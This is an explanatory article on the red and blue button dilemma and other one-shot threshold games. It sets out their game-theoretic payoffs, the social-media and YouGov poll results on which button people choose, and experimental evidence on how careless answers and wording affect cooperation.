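# Risking oneself for others in one-shot threshold games: what polls and experiments show

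## The two-button dilemma and what each choice risks

The red and blue button dilemma is a thought experiment about a vote that can kill some of the voters. Each person presses one of two buttons, once and in private. If more than half press blue, nobody dies. If fewer than half do, only those who pressed red survive. Pressing red is safe whatever the others do, while pressing blue is risky.

The two-button dilemma is the best-known one-shot threshold game. In these games, each player chooses once, without knowing the others' choices, between a safe option and a risky one that succeeds only if enough people choose it. The threshold is the number or share of people needed. Hunters play a threshold game when they decide whether to join a chase that needs the whole party, as do neighbours deciding whether to pay towards a well that will be dug only if the pledges cover the price. Psychologists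 and economists have run such games in the laboratory for real money.

The button question circulated online for three years before it became famous. The earliest version listed in Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question* is a Reddit poll from April 2023, and a version with pills instead of buttons appeared on X that August. Tim Urban, who writes the blog *Wait But Why*, posted the version that became famous as a poll on X on 24 April 2026. It drew more than 22 million views in three days and started a fierce argument between people who each thought the answer was obvious.

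### The rules and the payoffs

Urban asked readers to imagine a secret ballot in which every person on the planet must choose between a red button and a blue one. If blue gets more than half of the presses, "everyone survives". If it gets less than half, "only people who pressed the red button survive". According to Pirate Wires' *Which Button Would You Press* (2026), Urban later clarified that even toddlers would have to vote, each in a private room and without help. With toddlers voting, a unanimous red vote is almost impossible.

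Urban's wording covers cases where more or less than half choose blue, but not an exact tie. The 2023 pill version did cover ties, because blue takers died unless more than half chose blue. Urban's rule can be read the same way, with a tie counting as a failure for blue, though with some eight billion voters, how a tie is treated makes no practical difference.

What a single voter's press does depends on where the other votes fall:

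| | Blue fails whatever this voter does | Blue is exactly one vote short | Blue succeeds whatever this voter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter presses red** | Voter lives, blue pressers die | Voter lives, blue pressers die | Everyone lives |
| **Voter presses blue** | Voter dies with the other blue pressers | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

For a voter who cares only about staying alive, red weakly dominates blue, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. In the left-hand column, red saves this voter and blue does not. In the other two, the voter lives either way. (Strict dominance would require red to be better in every column.) Kreuder (2026), in *Pressing the Button*, reached the same conclusion using a grid with only two columns, for blue failing and blue succeeding. That grid is enough for a selfish voter, but it omits the only situation in which pressing blue does any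 good, when the voter holds the deciding vote. Pirate Wires called red the dominant strategy but allowed an exception for a voter who holds the deciding vote and whose mother, whom they love, pressed blue.

Everyone survives if all press red, because only blue voters can die, or if all press blue, because the threshold is met. Both votes are Nash equilibria, meaning that no voter could do better by switching alone. For voters who care only about survival, so is every other vote in which blue wins. Steven Conway, who teaches game studies at Swinburne University, wrote in *Them or us?* (Open Forum, 2026) that the red choice leads to "the" Nash equilibrium and linked blue to the Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. But both unanimous votes are Nash equilibria and Pareto optimal. Self-interest supports unanimous red more strongly,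 because a lone voter who switches to blue dies, whereas one who switches from unanimous blue to red loses nothing.

A blue vote leaves more room for error than a red one. Everyone survives even if nearly half of people press red, but a red vote saves everyone only if it is unanimous, because anyone who pressed blue dies. Among eight billion people, a 1% blue share means 80 million deaths. The toll rises with the blue share to nearly four billion at just under half, then drops to zero once blue reaches the threshold.

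### When concern for others outweighs the risk

Most people who argue for blue understand the left-hand column, but they also care what happens to the others, so the middle column matters to them. In that column, a single vote decides whether the threshold is reached. The chance of casting that vote is tiny, but about four billion lives depend on it, so anyone judging whether the risk is worth taking has to multiply the two.

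A probability density f can represent a voter's beliefs about what share of the others will press blue. It is a curve that is high over shares the voter finds likely and low over the rest, with a total area of 1 under it. The area to the left of one half, F(½), is the voter's probability that blue fails. Because shares among N voters come in steps of about 1/N, the probability that the others leave blue exactly one vote short is about f(½)/N, the height of the curve at one half times the width of one step. In that case, pressing blue saves the others who pressed blue, about N/2 people. The expected number of lives saved is the probability times the number of people, which is f(½)/2 because N cancels out.

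On the other side is the voter's own life, lost with probability F(½). Let w be the weight the voter gives to a stranger's life relative to their own, so that w = 1 means full impartiality and w = 0.1 means valuing one's own life as much as ten strangers' lives. Then blue is worth the risk when

w · f(½)/2 > F(½),

and the break-even weight is 2F(½)/f(½).

This form of argument comes from Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, who used it in 2007 to explain why altruistic people might vote in large elections. As Neal (2026) restates it in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the probability that one vote changes the result falls in proportion to the number of voters while the total benefit rises in the same proportion, so the expected benefit need not vanish however large the electorate is. Voting in an election takes an hour or so, whereas a vote in the button dilemma carries a chance of death,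 which depends on the same beliefs that determine how much good the vote might do.

Four sets of beliefs about the share of people who choose blue show how much the answer can change. The first treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The other three are normal distributions (bell curves) with different centres and spreads.

| Belief about the blue share | Chance that blue fails, F(½) | Expected lives saved, f(½)/2 | Break-even w |
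|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 1 |
| Mean 60%, standard deviation 10 points | 16% | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| Mean 40%, standard deviation 10 points | 84% | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Mean 40%, standard deviation 3 points | 99.96% | 0.026 | 39 |

If a voter thinks every possible share of blue votes is equally likely and there are eight billion voters, pressing blue has a one in eight billion chance of saving four billion people, or half a life on average. It also carries a 50% chance of dying, so only someone who values a stranger's life at least as highly as their own breaks even. For a voter who expects about 60% blue, give or take ten points, pressing blue is worth the risk even if they value their own life as much as seven strangers' lives.

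The voter in the third row thinks blue will probably lose and puts the chance of dying at 84%, yet a fully impartial person with these beliefs would still press blue. The bell curve is as high at one half as in the second row, so the expected number of lives saved is also 1.21, which exceeds the expected loss of 0.84 of a life. The voter in the fourth row still expects 40%, but is so confident in that estimate that a close vote is nearly out of the question. With that much confidence, pressing blue makes sense only for someone who values a stranger's life at least 39 times as much as their own.

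That last figure depends heavily on the thin tails of the bell curve. If the same voter allows a 5% chance of having misjudged the world completely, and spreads it evenly over all possible shares, the break-even weight falls from 39 to about 20. That is still far more altruism than anyone could reasonably ask for, but the halving shows how much a small change in assumptions can move these numbers when beliefs are extreme. The spread in the table reflects ignorance of which way humanity leans, not chance variation in individual votes. If voters pressed independently and everyone knew that each had exactly a 55% chance of pressing blue, the blue share among eight billion would be fixed to within a few thousandths of a percentage point, and a single vote would neither save anyone nor put the voter at risk.

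Some general limits hold without assuming a bell curve. *Casting the Decisive Vote*, an essay on elections, derives that the chance of one vote deciding a simple two-way contest is at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters, N. The underdog can win in about N/2 ways, from a bare majority to a clean sweep, and if a bare majority is the most likely of these, its probability must be at least the average. For the buttons, this means the break-even weight is at most 1 when blue is the favourite or level with red. When red is the favourite, the break-even weight is at most the odds against blue, which is 9 if blue has a 10% chance of winning and 99 if it has a 1% chance. *Utilitarianism and Voting* makes a slightly stronger claim about ordinary elections, that the chance of a decisive vote is often above 1/N, so a vote in a competitive race is worth about as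 much as giving one person the average benefit of the better candidate.

These results bear on the most common argument for red. Soave (2026), in *You Should Press the Red Button, Never the Blue Button*, a column for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that among eight billion people the odds of being the tipping point are so low that one would have to be crazy to pick blue. Those odds don't matter to a selfish voter, who gains nothing from casting the decisive vote. An altruistic voter has to multiply them by the number of lives a decisive vote would save. Kreuder calls a decisive press a near statistical impossibility, but notes that the number of lives at stake may make up for the low probability. Anyone who argues for red on the numbers has to claim that blue is likely to lose and that the result will not be close, not just that each person has one vote in eight billion.

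Kreuder's essay also contains a better argument for red, about how high a w anyone can demand. The philosopher Peter Singer has long argued that a passer-by must wade into a pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruins their shoes. Kreuder points out that a duty to ruin one's shoes does not obviously extend to a duty to risk one's life. Pressing blue may be supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what morality requires. People with young children might add that their own death would also harm others, which amounts to a lower w. Defenders of blue can argue in response that if four billion deaths would also wreck the world for the survivors, a decisive vote is worth more than the number of lives saved. The formula does not determine the right w, and people disagree about it in good faith.

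It also counts only what a vote causes. Some decision theorists think a choice should count as evidence too. People who reason alike tend to choose alike, so pressing blue would be a sign that many others are pressing it, and evidential decision theory treats that as a reason to press it. Neal considers a referendum that passes only if more than half of all eligible people vote yes, which is the same threshold rule without the risk of death. He rejects evidential reasoning there because a voter's choice changes only the voter's estimate of what others will do. Neal also describes a case where most conscientious people are conservative. Evidential reasoning would imply that a conscientious liberal should stay at home, since voting would be a sign that other conscientious people are voting too. Readers who still accept evidential reasoning have somewhat more reason to press blue than the table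 suggests if they think people like them lean blue, and more reason to press red if they suspect that most people who do these calculations press red.

### Three related games

Much of the disagreement over the buttons is about which older game they resemble, and commentators first compared them to the prisoner's dilemma. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each authorised a payment of $1 million to the other. Each can secretly cancel that payment and send $1,000 to herself. Whatever Sue does, Alice ends up $1,000 richer by cancelling, and the same goes for Sue, so two selfish people both cancel and leave with $1,000 each when they could have had $1 million each. Game theorists call leaving the payment alone "cooperating" and cancelling it "defecting", and they say that defection strictly dominates because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

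In a social dilemma, each person does better by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if all do so. The button dilemma meets the first condition only weakly, since the selfish button is never worse for the person pressing it but is better only in some cases. It does not meet the second condition because, as Soave points out, everyone lives when each person presses the button that is best for themselves.

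The stag hunt comes closer. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story, as retold in Stanford University's *Other Dilemmas*, a group hunting a deer will lose it if even one hunter wanders off, while any hunter can catch a rabbit alone. In Shor's (2005) two-person version, the hunters get 10 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbit. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. Neither choice dominates, because each hunter does best by matching the other (10 rather than 8 for stag, 7 rather than 0 for rabbit). Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, but the rabbit equilibrium is less risky. With these payoffs, a selfish hunter should hunt stag only if the other is more than 7/9 (about 78%) likely to do so.

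A threshold public goods game extends the idea to larger groups and adds a temptation. Suppose five people have $5 each, and if at least three of them give up their money, all five receive $10. If fewer than three give, the givers lose their $5 and nobody receives the $10. If all five give, each ends up with $10, and if all five keep their money, each ends up with $5. A player has two reasons to keep the money. One is fear that the contribution will be wasted, and the other is greed, the wish to end up with $15 by letting three others pay.

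Compared with these games, the button dilemma has fear but no greed, because a red presser gets nothing extra when blue wins. It also gives a voter who wants above all to live no reason to take the risk. In the stag hunt, a selfish player can profit from taking the risk, and in the public goods game, a selfish player whose $5 completes the threshold turns it into $10. A voter who casts the deciding blue vote gains nothing personally, since they would also have survived by pressing red.

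### Whether blue is the cooperative choice

In all three older games, players do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone plays it safe ($1 million rather than $1,000, 10 rather than 7, and $10 rather than $5). That is a large part of why "cooperate" seems the right word in those games. In the button dilemma, everyone lives whether all choose blue or all choose red, so some people conclude that choosing blue shouldn't be called cooperating.

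Soave is one of them. If nobody pressed blue there would be nobody to save, so in this view the blue pressers create the danger they ask others to remove. Soave compares them to travellers who have a safe path through the jungle but choose the one with quicksand, counting on enough others to come in after them. In this view, the blue pressers have an obligation to everybody else, and they are the selfish ones. A successful stag hunt provides meat, but a successful blue vote only leaves the world as it was before the vote.

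Those who call blue cooperative argue that a unanimous red vote is possible only in theory, because the voters include toddlers, people who misread the question, and people who press blue because they expect their family to. Suppose 5% of the world, or 400 million people, will press blue regardless of what others think. If the other 95% all press red, those 400 million die, and if they all press blue, nobody does. So if everyone who is free to deliberate cooperates, the outcome is again better than if they all choose safety, though the 400 million get the benefit and those who join them take the risk. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Red vs Blue* made roughly this argument and called red selfish, because a little coordination would make blue the better option for all. *What a Viral Internet Dilemma Says About Us*, an article in the student newspaper Concordiensis,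 likewise treats the problem as one of trust, since everyone would live if enough people trusted one another to press blue, but they doubt that others will.

Both sides have the payoffs right but disagree about how to treat the blue votes that will be cast regardless. Someone who takes those votes as given sees a rescue that needs a majority. Others consider them a mistake and think the rescue would be unnecessary if fewer people volunteered for it. They can add that each volunteer adds one death if the rescue fails. This second view is harder to hold about a two-year-old than about an adult who has thought it over, and Soave's column does not discuss children.

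Neal warns that "cooperate" and "defect" carry moral connotations that are irrelevant to players assumed to care only about money, and that these should not sway anyone's judgement of what is rational for such players. The same caution applies to polls, because describing blue as cooperation implies that it is the decent answer, while describing it as walking into quicksand implies the opposite.

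## What the polls found

Blue won each of the four best-known online polls of the button dilemma, with 55% to 70% of the vote. Its lead was larger in surveys designed to represent the American public, where about three people chose blue for every one who chose red. None of these polls had stakes, unlike a vote on one small social network in which some users could lose their accounts.

### Polls on social media

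According to Know Your Meme, about 2,600 people pressed blue and 1,100 pressed red in the 2023 Reddit poll, while some 300 others only looked at the results. The pill version came from the 12-year-old child of an X user called lisatomic5, and nearly 65% of voters took the blue pill. Urban's poll in April 2026 drew more votes but had a smaller blue majority. Four days later, the YouTuber MrBeast posted almost the same question, adding "BE HONEST" at the end. *Tech Earnings Quadkill, Red Button vs Blue Button* (2026), an episode of the technology and business podcast TBPN, gave MrBeast's result as 55% for blue.

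| Poll | Date | Who votes in the scenario | Size | Blue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/polls (Reddit) | 20 April 2023 | "The people" | About 3,700 votes | 70% |
| lisatomic5 (X) | 13 August 2023 | Everyone answering the poll | 68,774 votes | 64.9% |
| Tim Urban (X) | 24 April 2026 | Everyone in the world | Over 95,500 votes | 57.9% |
| MrBeast (X) | 28 April 2026 | Everyone on earth | About 10 million views | 55% |

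The people who voted in Urban's poll followed him or happened to see it in their feeds, and cared enough to vote. The margin of error would have been about 0.3 percentage points for a random sample of humanity, but that figure does not account for bias in who voted. The post had about 235 views for every vote. Suppose each view was a different person and the viewers were evenly divided, but 0.50% of those who favoured blue voted and only 0.36% of those who favoured red. Blue would still have won with 58%. The bias could just as easily have run the other way, with red's supporters keener to vote, and collecting another million votes in the same way would not have shown which was true.

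Voters also heard one another's arguments. On the day Urban posted, another X user wrote that there was "ZERO logical reason" to press blue, and that post had more than 630,000 views within three days. MrBeast asked four days into the argument, so many of his voters had probably already heard the case for red.

The podcast's audience preferred red. The hosts of TBPN read out Urban's question, discussed both buttons and said that a "hyper rational" person would press red. They then asked viewers to type 1 for red or 2 for blue in the live chat, and at one point only about a third were choosing blue. These viewers follow technology and business news, had just heard red described as the rational answer, and were voting in public, any of which could explain the result. A philosophy forum thread called *To blue or not to blue?* produced a close result, but from only 25 votes, and even a random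 sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 20 points.

Blue's share fell with each successive poll in the table, but that is not evidence that people became less willing to take the risk. Walsh (2026), in *Science Corner*, compared the pill poll with Urban's and noted that the people who posted them may have very different audiences, and that X's algorithm may show each poll to a different set of users. The questions also differed. The pill version involved only people answering the poll, so there were no toddlers to rescue, yet blue got a larger share than in Urban's poll.

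### Surveys of the American public

YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026) provides better evidence because the polling company chose whom to ask. YouGov questioned 1,112 adult US citizens online between 1 and 5 May 2026. A random half got Urban's question with "Imagine that" added at the start. The other half got the same question with yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red. Both halves could also answer "not sure".

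In the red and blue version, 64% chose the risky option (blue), 19% chose the safe one (red) and 17% were unsure. In the purple and yellow version, 62% chose the risky option (yellow), 24% chose the safe one (purple) and 14% were unsure. Among those who chose, 77% took the risky option with the usual colours and 72% with the new ones. The risky option would have had a majority in both versions even if every unsure person had chosen the safe one.

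YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.9 points for the whole sample, after allowing for weighting. For half the sample the margin is about 5.5 points, and for a difference between the halves it is nearly 8. Chance could therefore easily explain the two-point gap between blue and yellow, and also the five-point gap between red and purple, which has a margin of about 6.5.

YouGov selects respondents from a panel of people who signed up to take surveys, so the sample was not strictly random. It then weights their answers so that the sample matches the country on sex, age, race, education, region and past voting. The weights ranged from 0.05 to 6.5, so one person's answer could count more than 120 times as much as another's. Weighting cannot correct for traits that YouGov has no target for. If people who volunteer for panels are more willing than average to help strangers, the survey will overstate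 support for the risky option.

An earlier survey had a similar result. According to the podcast TBPN, the American political pollster David Shor put the question to a large, nationally representative sample, and blue won by about three to one. The ratios in the YouGov survey were 3.4 to one for blue and 2.6 to one for yellow. The podcast also described a poll of 14,000 people, possibly the same one, that compared button choices with answers to 204 personality questions. One of the four best predictors was the statement "I tell the truth". People who strongly agreed with it were more likely to press blue, though blue also won among those who did not. Part of the link may come from a wish to look good, since calling oneself truthful and saying one would press blue are both flattering.

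Blue led by much more in both surveys than in Urban's and MrBeast's polls. Differences in party, age and sex between X users and the general public probably don't explain the whole gap. Republicans were the least likely to choose blue of all the groups YouGov reported, but 60% of them still did, excluding those who were unsure. That is slightly more than the share among Urban's voters, though a narrower group, such as young Republican men, might fall below Urban's share. Blue's share ranged from 55% to 77% across polls taken within two weeks in 2026. That range is three times as wide as the seven-point drop between the pill poll and Urban's, which is another reason not to treat the drop as a trend.

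All the respondents in these two surveys were American. Adult US citizens make up only about 3% of the people who would vote in the dilemma, and willingness to cooperate varies between countries. Pirate Wires similarly argued that a worldwide majority for blue was far from certain, whatever polls on X had shown, especially if voters faced a real threat of death.

### Differences by sex, age, education and party

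YouGov reported results only for groups of at least 100 people, which excluded Black and Hispanic respondents. The main groups answered as follows, in percentages that include the unsure:

| Group | Blue (risky) | Red (safe) | Not sure | Yellow (risky) | Purple (safe) | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 64 | 19 | 17 | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Men | 59 | 23 | 18 | 61 | 28 | 11 |
| Women | 68 | 16 | 17 | 63 | 20 | 17 |
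| Aged 18–29 | 59 | 21 | 20 | 56 | 31 | 13 |
| Aged 30–44 | 54 | 25 | 20 | 63 | 23 | 14 |
| Aged 45–64 | 70 | 16 | 13 | 59 | 26 | 15 |
| Aged 65 and over | 68 | 15 | 17 | 70 | 16 | 14 |
| No college degree | 58 | 19 | 23 | 61 | 24 | 15 |
| College degree | 74 | 19 | 7 | 64 | 24 | 12 |
| Democrats | 75 | 13 | 12 | 73 | 17 | 10 |
| Independents | 66 | 14 | 20 | 52 | 25 | 22 |
| Republicans | 49 | 32 | 18 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
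| Harris voters, 2024 | 77 | 13 | 10 | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Trump voters, 2024 | 52 | 32 | 16 | 64 | 29 | 6 |

If weighting adds as much error within each group as it does overall, the margins of error for these groups are between about 7 and 13 points. Combining the two versions narrows the margins. In the combined results, about 26% of men and 18% of women chose the safe button, as did about 26% of the youngest group and 15% of the oldest. Both differences are slightly larger than their margins of error. People aged 45 to 64 chose blue much more often than those aged 30 to 44 in one version, but chose yellow slightly less often in the other. This reversal is probably due to chance rather than colour.

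In the red and blue version, graduates and people without a degree were equally likely to press red (19% of each group). More graduates chose blue (74% against 58%) because fewer of them were unsure. Among those who picked a button, blue's share was 80% for graduates and 75% for people without a degree, and in the purple and yellow version the two groups were only a point apart. Income followed the same pattern in the red and blue version. People with family incomes above $100,000 were much more likely to choose blue than people below $50,000 (75% against 57%), but 18% of each group pressed red. In the purple and yellow version, however, 28% of the poorer group chose the safe button, compared with 17% of the richer group.

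The clearest difference was between parties. Across both versions, about 74% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans took the risky option, a gap of 18 points with a margin of error of about 9 points.

### Party colours

Blue is the Democratic Party's colour and red the Republican Party's, so some Republicans may have avoided the blue button because of its colour rather than the risk. At first sight, the YouGov figures fit that idea. Among Republicans, 49% chose the risky option when it was blue and 63% when it was yellow, while the share of Democrats choosing it barely changed, from 75% to 73%.

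The Republican change of 14 points has a margin of error of just over 14, so it narrowly misses the usual standard for ruling out chance. The change in the gap between the parties is a better test. That gap fell from 26 points to 10 when their colours disappeared, a change of 16 with a margin of about 18. Sorting people by their 2024 vote gives a somewhat stronger result. The gap between Harris and Trump voters fell from 25 points to 6, a change of 19 with a margin of about 17. But most of these are the same people grouped differently, so the second result does not independently confirm the first.

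This explanation doesn't account for independents, who have no party colour. They moved as far as Republicans did but in the opposite direction, falling from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow. That change has a margin of error of about 13 points and is slightly stronger statistically than the Republican one.

The share of Republicans choosing the safe button fell only from 32% to 29% when it stopped being red, while the share who were unsure fell from 18% to 8%. Among Republicans who picked a button, support for the risky option rose by eight points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The colour may still have mattered if Republicans who disliked pressing blue said they were unsure instead of switching to red. But YouGov had only about 160 Republicans in each version, and it would have needed nearly 500 people from each party in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 16-point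 change in the gap between the parties.

### Careless answers

Some people answer polls without reading the question properly. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) measured how common this is by giving people choices with only one sensible answer. They recruited 74 undergraduates for a laboratory experiment, 548 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (a website where people do small tasks for pay) and 385 people from Prolific (a similar site with a more carefully selected pool). All had passed a comprehension test.

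In one game, a player who cooperated earned $17 if the other player also cooperated and $12 if not. A player who refused earned $16 and $10 in the same two cases, and left the other player worse off. Neither a selfish nor a generous person had any reason to refuse. The researchers counted how many refused anyway, and they varied the order of the options to catch people who just took the first. They estimated that 14% of the students, 19% of the Prolific participants and 60% of the Mechanical Turk workers made choices unrelated to the payoffs.

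Random answers pull a result towards an even split. If a fraction γ of voters choose at random and a fraction p of the others press blue, blue's share of the poll will be

γ/2 + (1 − γ)p.

If 19% of respondents answered at random, the rate Gupta and colleagues found on Prolific, then YouGov's 77% for blue would rise to about 83% among careful respondents, and Urban's 58% would rise to 60%. Random answers would split evenly between red and blue, so they cannot turn a red majority among careful voters into a blue majority overall. Only 23% of the people who picked a button in YouGov's red and blue version chose red, so at most about 46% of them can have been guessing.

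Random answers can also create false differences between groups. Suppose 80% of the careful people in each of two groups would press blue, but 30% of one group answer at random. Only 71% of that group would press blue, so it would look more selfish than the other group although it was only less attentive.

Careless people could distort a poll more if they all made the same mistake. Someone skimming Urban's question sees blue next to "everyone survives" and may choose it without reading on to the risk. Soave suspected something like this, writing that blue appeals most to people who think about the question for no more than five seconds. If 16% of Urban's voters had pressed blue in this way, the rest would have been evenly divided. To cancel out the majorities in the YouGov survey, such people would have to make up 54% of those who picked a button in the red and blue version and 44% in the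 purple and yellow one. Those figures are far above the rates of carelessness in the laboratory and on Prolific, but below the rate on Mechanical Turk. The YouGov survey contained 78 other questions, so some respondents may have been hurrying by the time they reached the buttons.

People who answer quickly may have read the question correctly but might still change their minds with more time. One of the podcast's hosts remarked that people scrolling through social media answer at once out of curiosity because nothing is at stake. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, pressed blue on instinct, then decided after a moment's thought that red was clearly right. A co-host of TBPN also started with blue and was persuaded to switch to red, but then returned to blue, reasoning that some people were bound to press the wrong button and a blue majority would save them.

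## How wording changes the answer

Critics of the blue button often rewrite Urban's question to make blue look foolish. In the Pirate Wires version, nothing happens to voters who press red, but those who press blue die unless more than half of all voters press blue. Soave proposed almost the same wording and suspected it would get different poll results, "even though the scenario is exactly the same".

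The scenario is indeed the same. Urban's wording and this danger wording lead to the same result for a voter in every case:

| Blue's share | Voter presses | Urban's wording | Danger wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Red | Lives, because everyone survives | Lives, because nothing happens to red pressers |
| More than half | Blue | Lives, because everyone survives | Lives, because enough others pressed blue |
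| Less than half | Red | Lives, because red pressers survive | Lives, because nothing happens to red pressers |
| Less than half | Blue | Dies, because only red pressers survive | Dies, because too few others pressed blue |

Each voter's fate is the same under both wordings, so the death toll is too. Psychologists call it a framing effect when people answer two such versions differently. In the classic demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. 72% of these students chose the certain programme. Other students read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and 22% chose it.

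In the button dilemma, the chance that blue fails depends on how everyone else votes, and they have read the question too. Wording can therefore affect a person's vote by changing how they feel about the buttons or how they expect others to vote. In the disease problem, the students' reactions to the wording could not change the odds.

### What differs between the wordings

The danger wording makes red look like the default. People expect that "nothing happens" when they decline to take part, so pressing red seems like staying out of the game and pressing blue seems like entering it. Under Urban's wording, both presses are votes, so neither is a way of staying out. A meme collected by Know Your Meme exaggerates the contrast by marking one button "nothing happens" and the other as the entrance to the "ultimate death gamble". Another meme favors blue by reducing the question to "Red: only you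 live" and "Blue: everyone lives". It misstates the rules, since everyone who presses red lives and people who press blue may die.

The wordings also differ in which consequences a reader has to work out. Urban put "everyone survives" right after the blue button and never used the word "die", so a reader has to infer the danger to blue pressers from the statement that only red pressers survive. Soave complained that this "highly suggestive phrasing" makes blue pressers sound conscientious and red pressers self-involved. But the danger wording is suggestive too, because it describes only what happens to "you" and leaves a reader to work out that a blue vote might save other people. Pirate Wires thought the danger wording made it clear that blue pressers risk their lives needlessly, but toddlers would still be voting and might press blue.

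In 2023, an X user called Roko posted a more extreme version in which the risky option is to walk into a giant blender. The blender jams if at least half walk in, and anyone who does nothing is safe. Most people would find it much harder to walk into a blender than to press a button, even with the same chance of death.

Wording can also change who seems responsible for the deaths. A commenter in *ten variations on red pill blue pill*, a discussion on the rationality forum LessWrong, invented a mad scientist who makes captives choose between a yellow button labelled KILL and a green one labelled PEACE. Each press of KILL gives the presser a sticker and adds one to a counter, while PEACE does nothing. If the counter reaches half the number of captives, the scientist murders everyone without a sticker. Yellow corresponds to red and green to blue, but here the safe option is the one that brings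 a massacre closer. (The match is not quite perfect, because one captive could press KILL many times.)

The same commenter paired this with a second choice, between a button labelled SHRUG, which does nothing, and one labelled DEATH, which injects the presser with a poison capsule. For the choice to match the button dilemma, the capsules must kill unless more than half of the captives press DEATH, but the commenter accidentally reversed the condition. A reader who spotted the mistake said KILL would be harder to press than SHRUG, although both are safe for the presser, because anyone who pressed KILL might be responsible for many deaths. If people died after pressing DEATH, the reader would blame the killer and the people who had pressed it.

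### No sound test of the two wordings

Soave's suspicion is plausible, but no poll or experiment appears to have tested it by giving Urban's wording to one random group and the danger wording to another. YouGov divided its respondents at random, but only to compare button colours.

Blue did better in the two older online polls, which mentioned death, than in Urban's, which mentioned only survival. The 2023 Reddit poll began with the statement that if more than half pressed red, "everybody who pressed the blue button dies". In the pill version, people were also told that those who chose blue would die if blue failed to win a majority. These results don't fit the idea that mentioning death scares people away from blue. One possible reason is that the Reddit wording made a red majority the cause of the deaths, much as the KILL button does. But the polls' different audiences and dates could also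 explain the gap.

A proper test would not be expensive. If 70% of people would choose blue under one wording and 60% under the other, randomly dividing about 700 people between the two would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With weights as uneven as YouGov's, the test would need about 1,250 people for the same chance, only slightly more than YouGov questioned.

### Doing good or avoiding harm

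Economists have tested equivalent wordings more carefully in games played for money. Most of these experiments used linear public goods games, which have no threshold. Every contribution helps the group a little, whatever the total, but the giver gets back less than they put in.

In *Warm-glow versus cold-prickle*, Andreoni (1995) compared two descriptions of the same game. Participants played in groups of five, and each divided 60 tokens between a private account and a group account in each of ten rounds. In the positive version, a token in the private account earned its owner one cent, and a token in the group account earned every member, including the giver, half a cent. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent and earned the other four members two cents in total.

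In the negative version, Andreoni described the same effects as harm. A token in the private account still earned its owner one cent but took half a cent from each of the other four players. A token in the group account earned half a cent for the giver alone. Everyone also received 120 cents at the start of a round, which made the final earnings the same in both versions. For example, if all five players kept all their tokens, each would end up with 60 cents in either version. In the negative version, each would earn 60 cents, lose 120 because of the others' 240 private tokens, and receive the fixed 120.

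Participants contributed about a third of their tokens in the positive version and about a sixth in the negative one. Andreoni concluded that the pleasure of doing something good (the "warm glow") motivates people more than the discomfort of doing something bad (the "cold prickle"). A follow-up, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle* (Park, 2000), also found a difference in overall contributions, but it came mostly from people with an individualistic outlook. The negative wording had little effect on people with a cooperative outlook.

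If the same held for the buttons, Urban's emphasis on saving everyone would attract more blue votes than an equivalent warning that red pressers might help to kill people. The KILL button would then deter people less than the commenters on LessWrong supposed. But not all experiments on sharing support this. Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer (1986) found that people left more for the group when they were taking from a common pool than when they had to contribute their own money to it.

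*Taking games* (Flage, 2024), a meta-analysis of 39 experiments with 7,262 decisions in a simpler game, likewise found that people were more generous when the selfish act was taking. In the standard version, called a dictator game, one person decides how much money to give to another. In the taking version, the money starts with the other person and the decision-maker chooses how much to take. People left the recipient with more money in the taking version. The recipient makes no choice in either version, so the decision-maker doesn't have to guess whether they will cooperate. Wording can evidently change behaviour without changing expectations about what others will do, perhaps because taking feels worse than failing to give.

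It is therefore hard to predict from these studies which way a change of wording would move the button vote. The studies also compare helping others with harming them, whereas the danger wording replaces a benefit to others with a danger to oneself.

### The name of the game

Even a game's name can affect how people play it. Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) had American college students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, calling it the "Community Game" for some and the "Wall Street Game" for others. About two thirds cooperated in the first round of the Community Game, compared with about a third in the Wall Street Game. People who knew the players were unable to predict which of them would cooperate, and they greatly underestimated the effect of the name. A second experiment with Israeli pilots had similar results.

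A friendlier name for the game might make people want to cooperate, or it might lead them to expect cooperation from others. That expectation alone is enough to change the behaviour of a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates if they expect enough others to do so. Two experiments tested whether expectations explained the name's effect.

Martin Dufwenberg, Simon Gächter and Heike Hennig-Schmidt (2011) used a one-shot public goods game. They separately varied whether participants gave to a shared fund or took from it, and whether the instructions had a neutral name or referred to a community. They also asked participants what they expected others to contribute and what they thought others expected of them. The wording changed both kinds of expectation as well as the contributions. This fits the idea that people contribute to repay expected kindness, or to avoid the guilt of letting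 others down. But it doesn't prove that the expectations came first, because someone who already wants to contribute may assume that others do too.

Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and colleagues (2012) tested why a game's name affects cooperation. People cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma called the "Community Game" than in the same game called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled their own move. If the word "community" had simply made people want to cooperate, that player should still have cooperated more often in the "Community Game". The difference also disappeared when the players moved in turn and the second could see what the first had done.

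The researchers concluded that the name works as a coordination device. When two conditional cooperators choose at the same time, each wants to match the other, as in a stag hunt, and can use the name to guess what the other is likely to do. Neither needs the name once one player can see the other's move. The evidence for this explanation is strong, because if the name had lastingly changed people's wish to cooperate, its effect should have appeared in all three versions.

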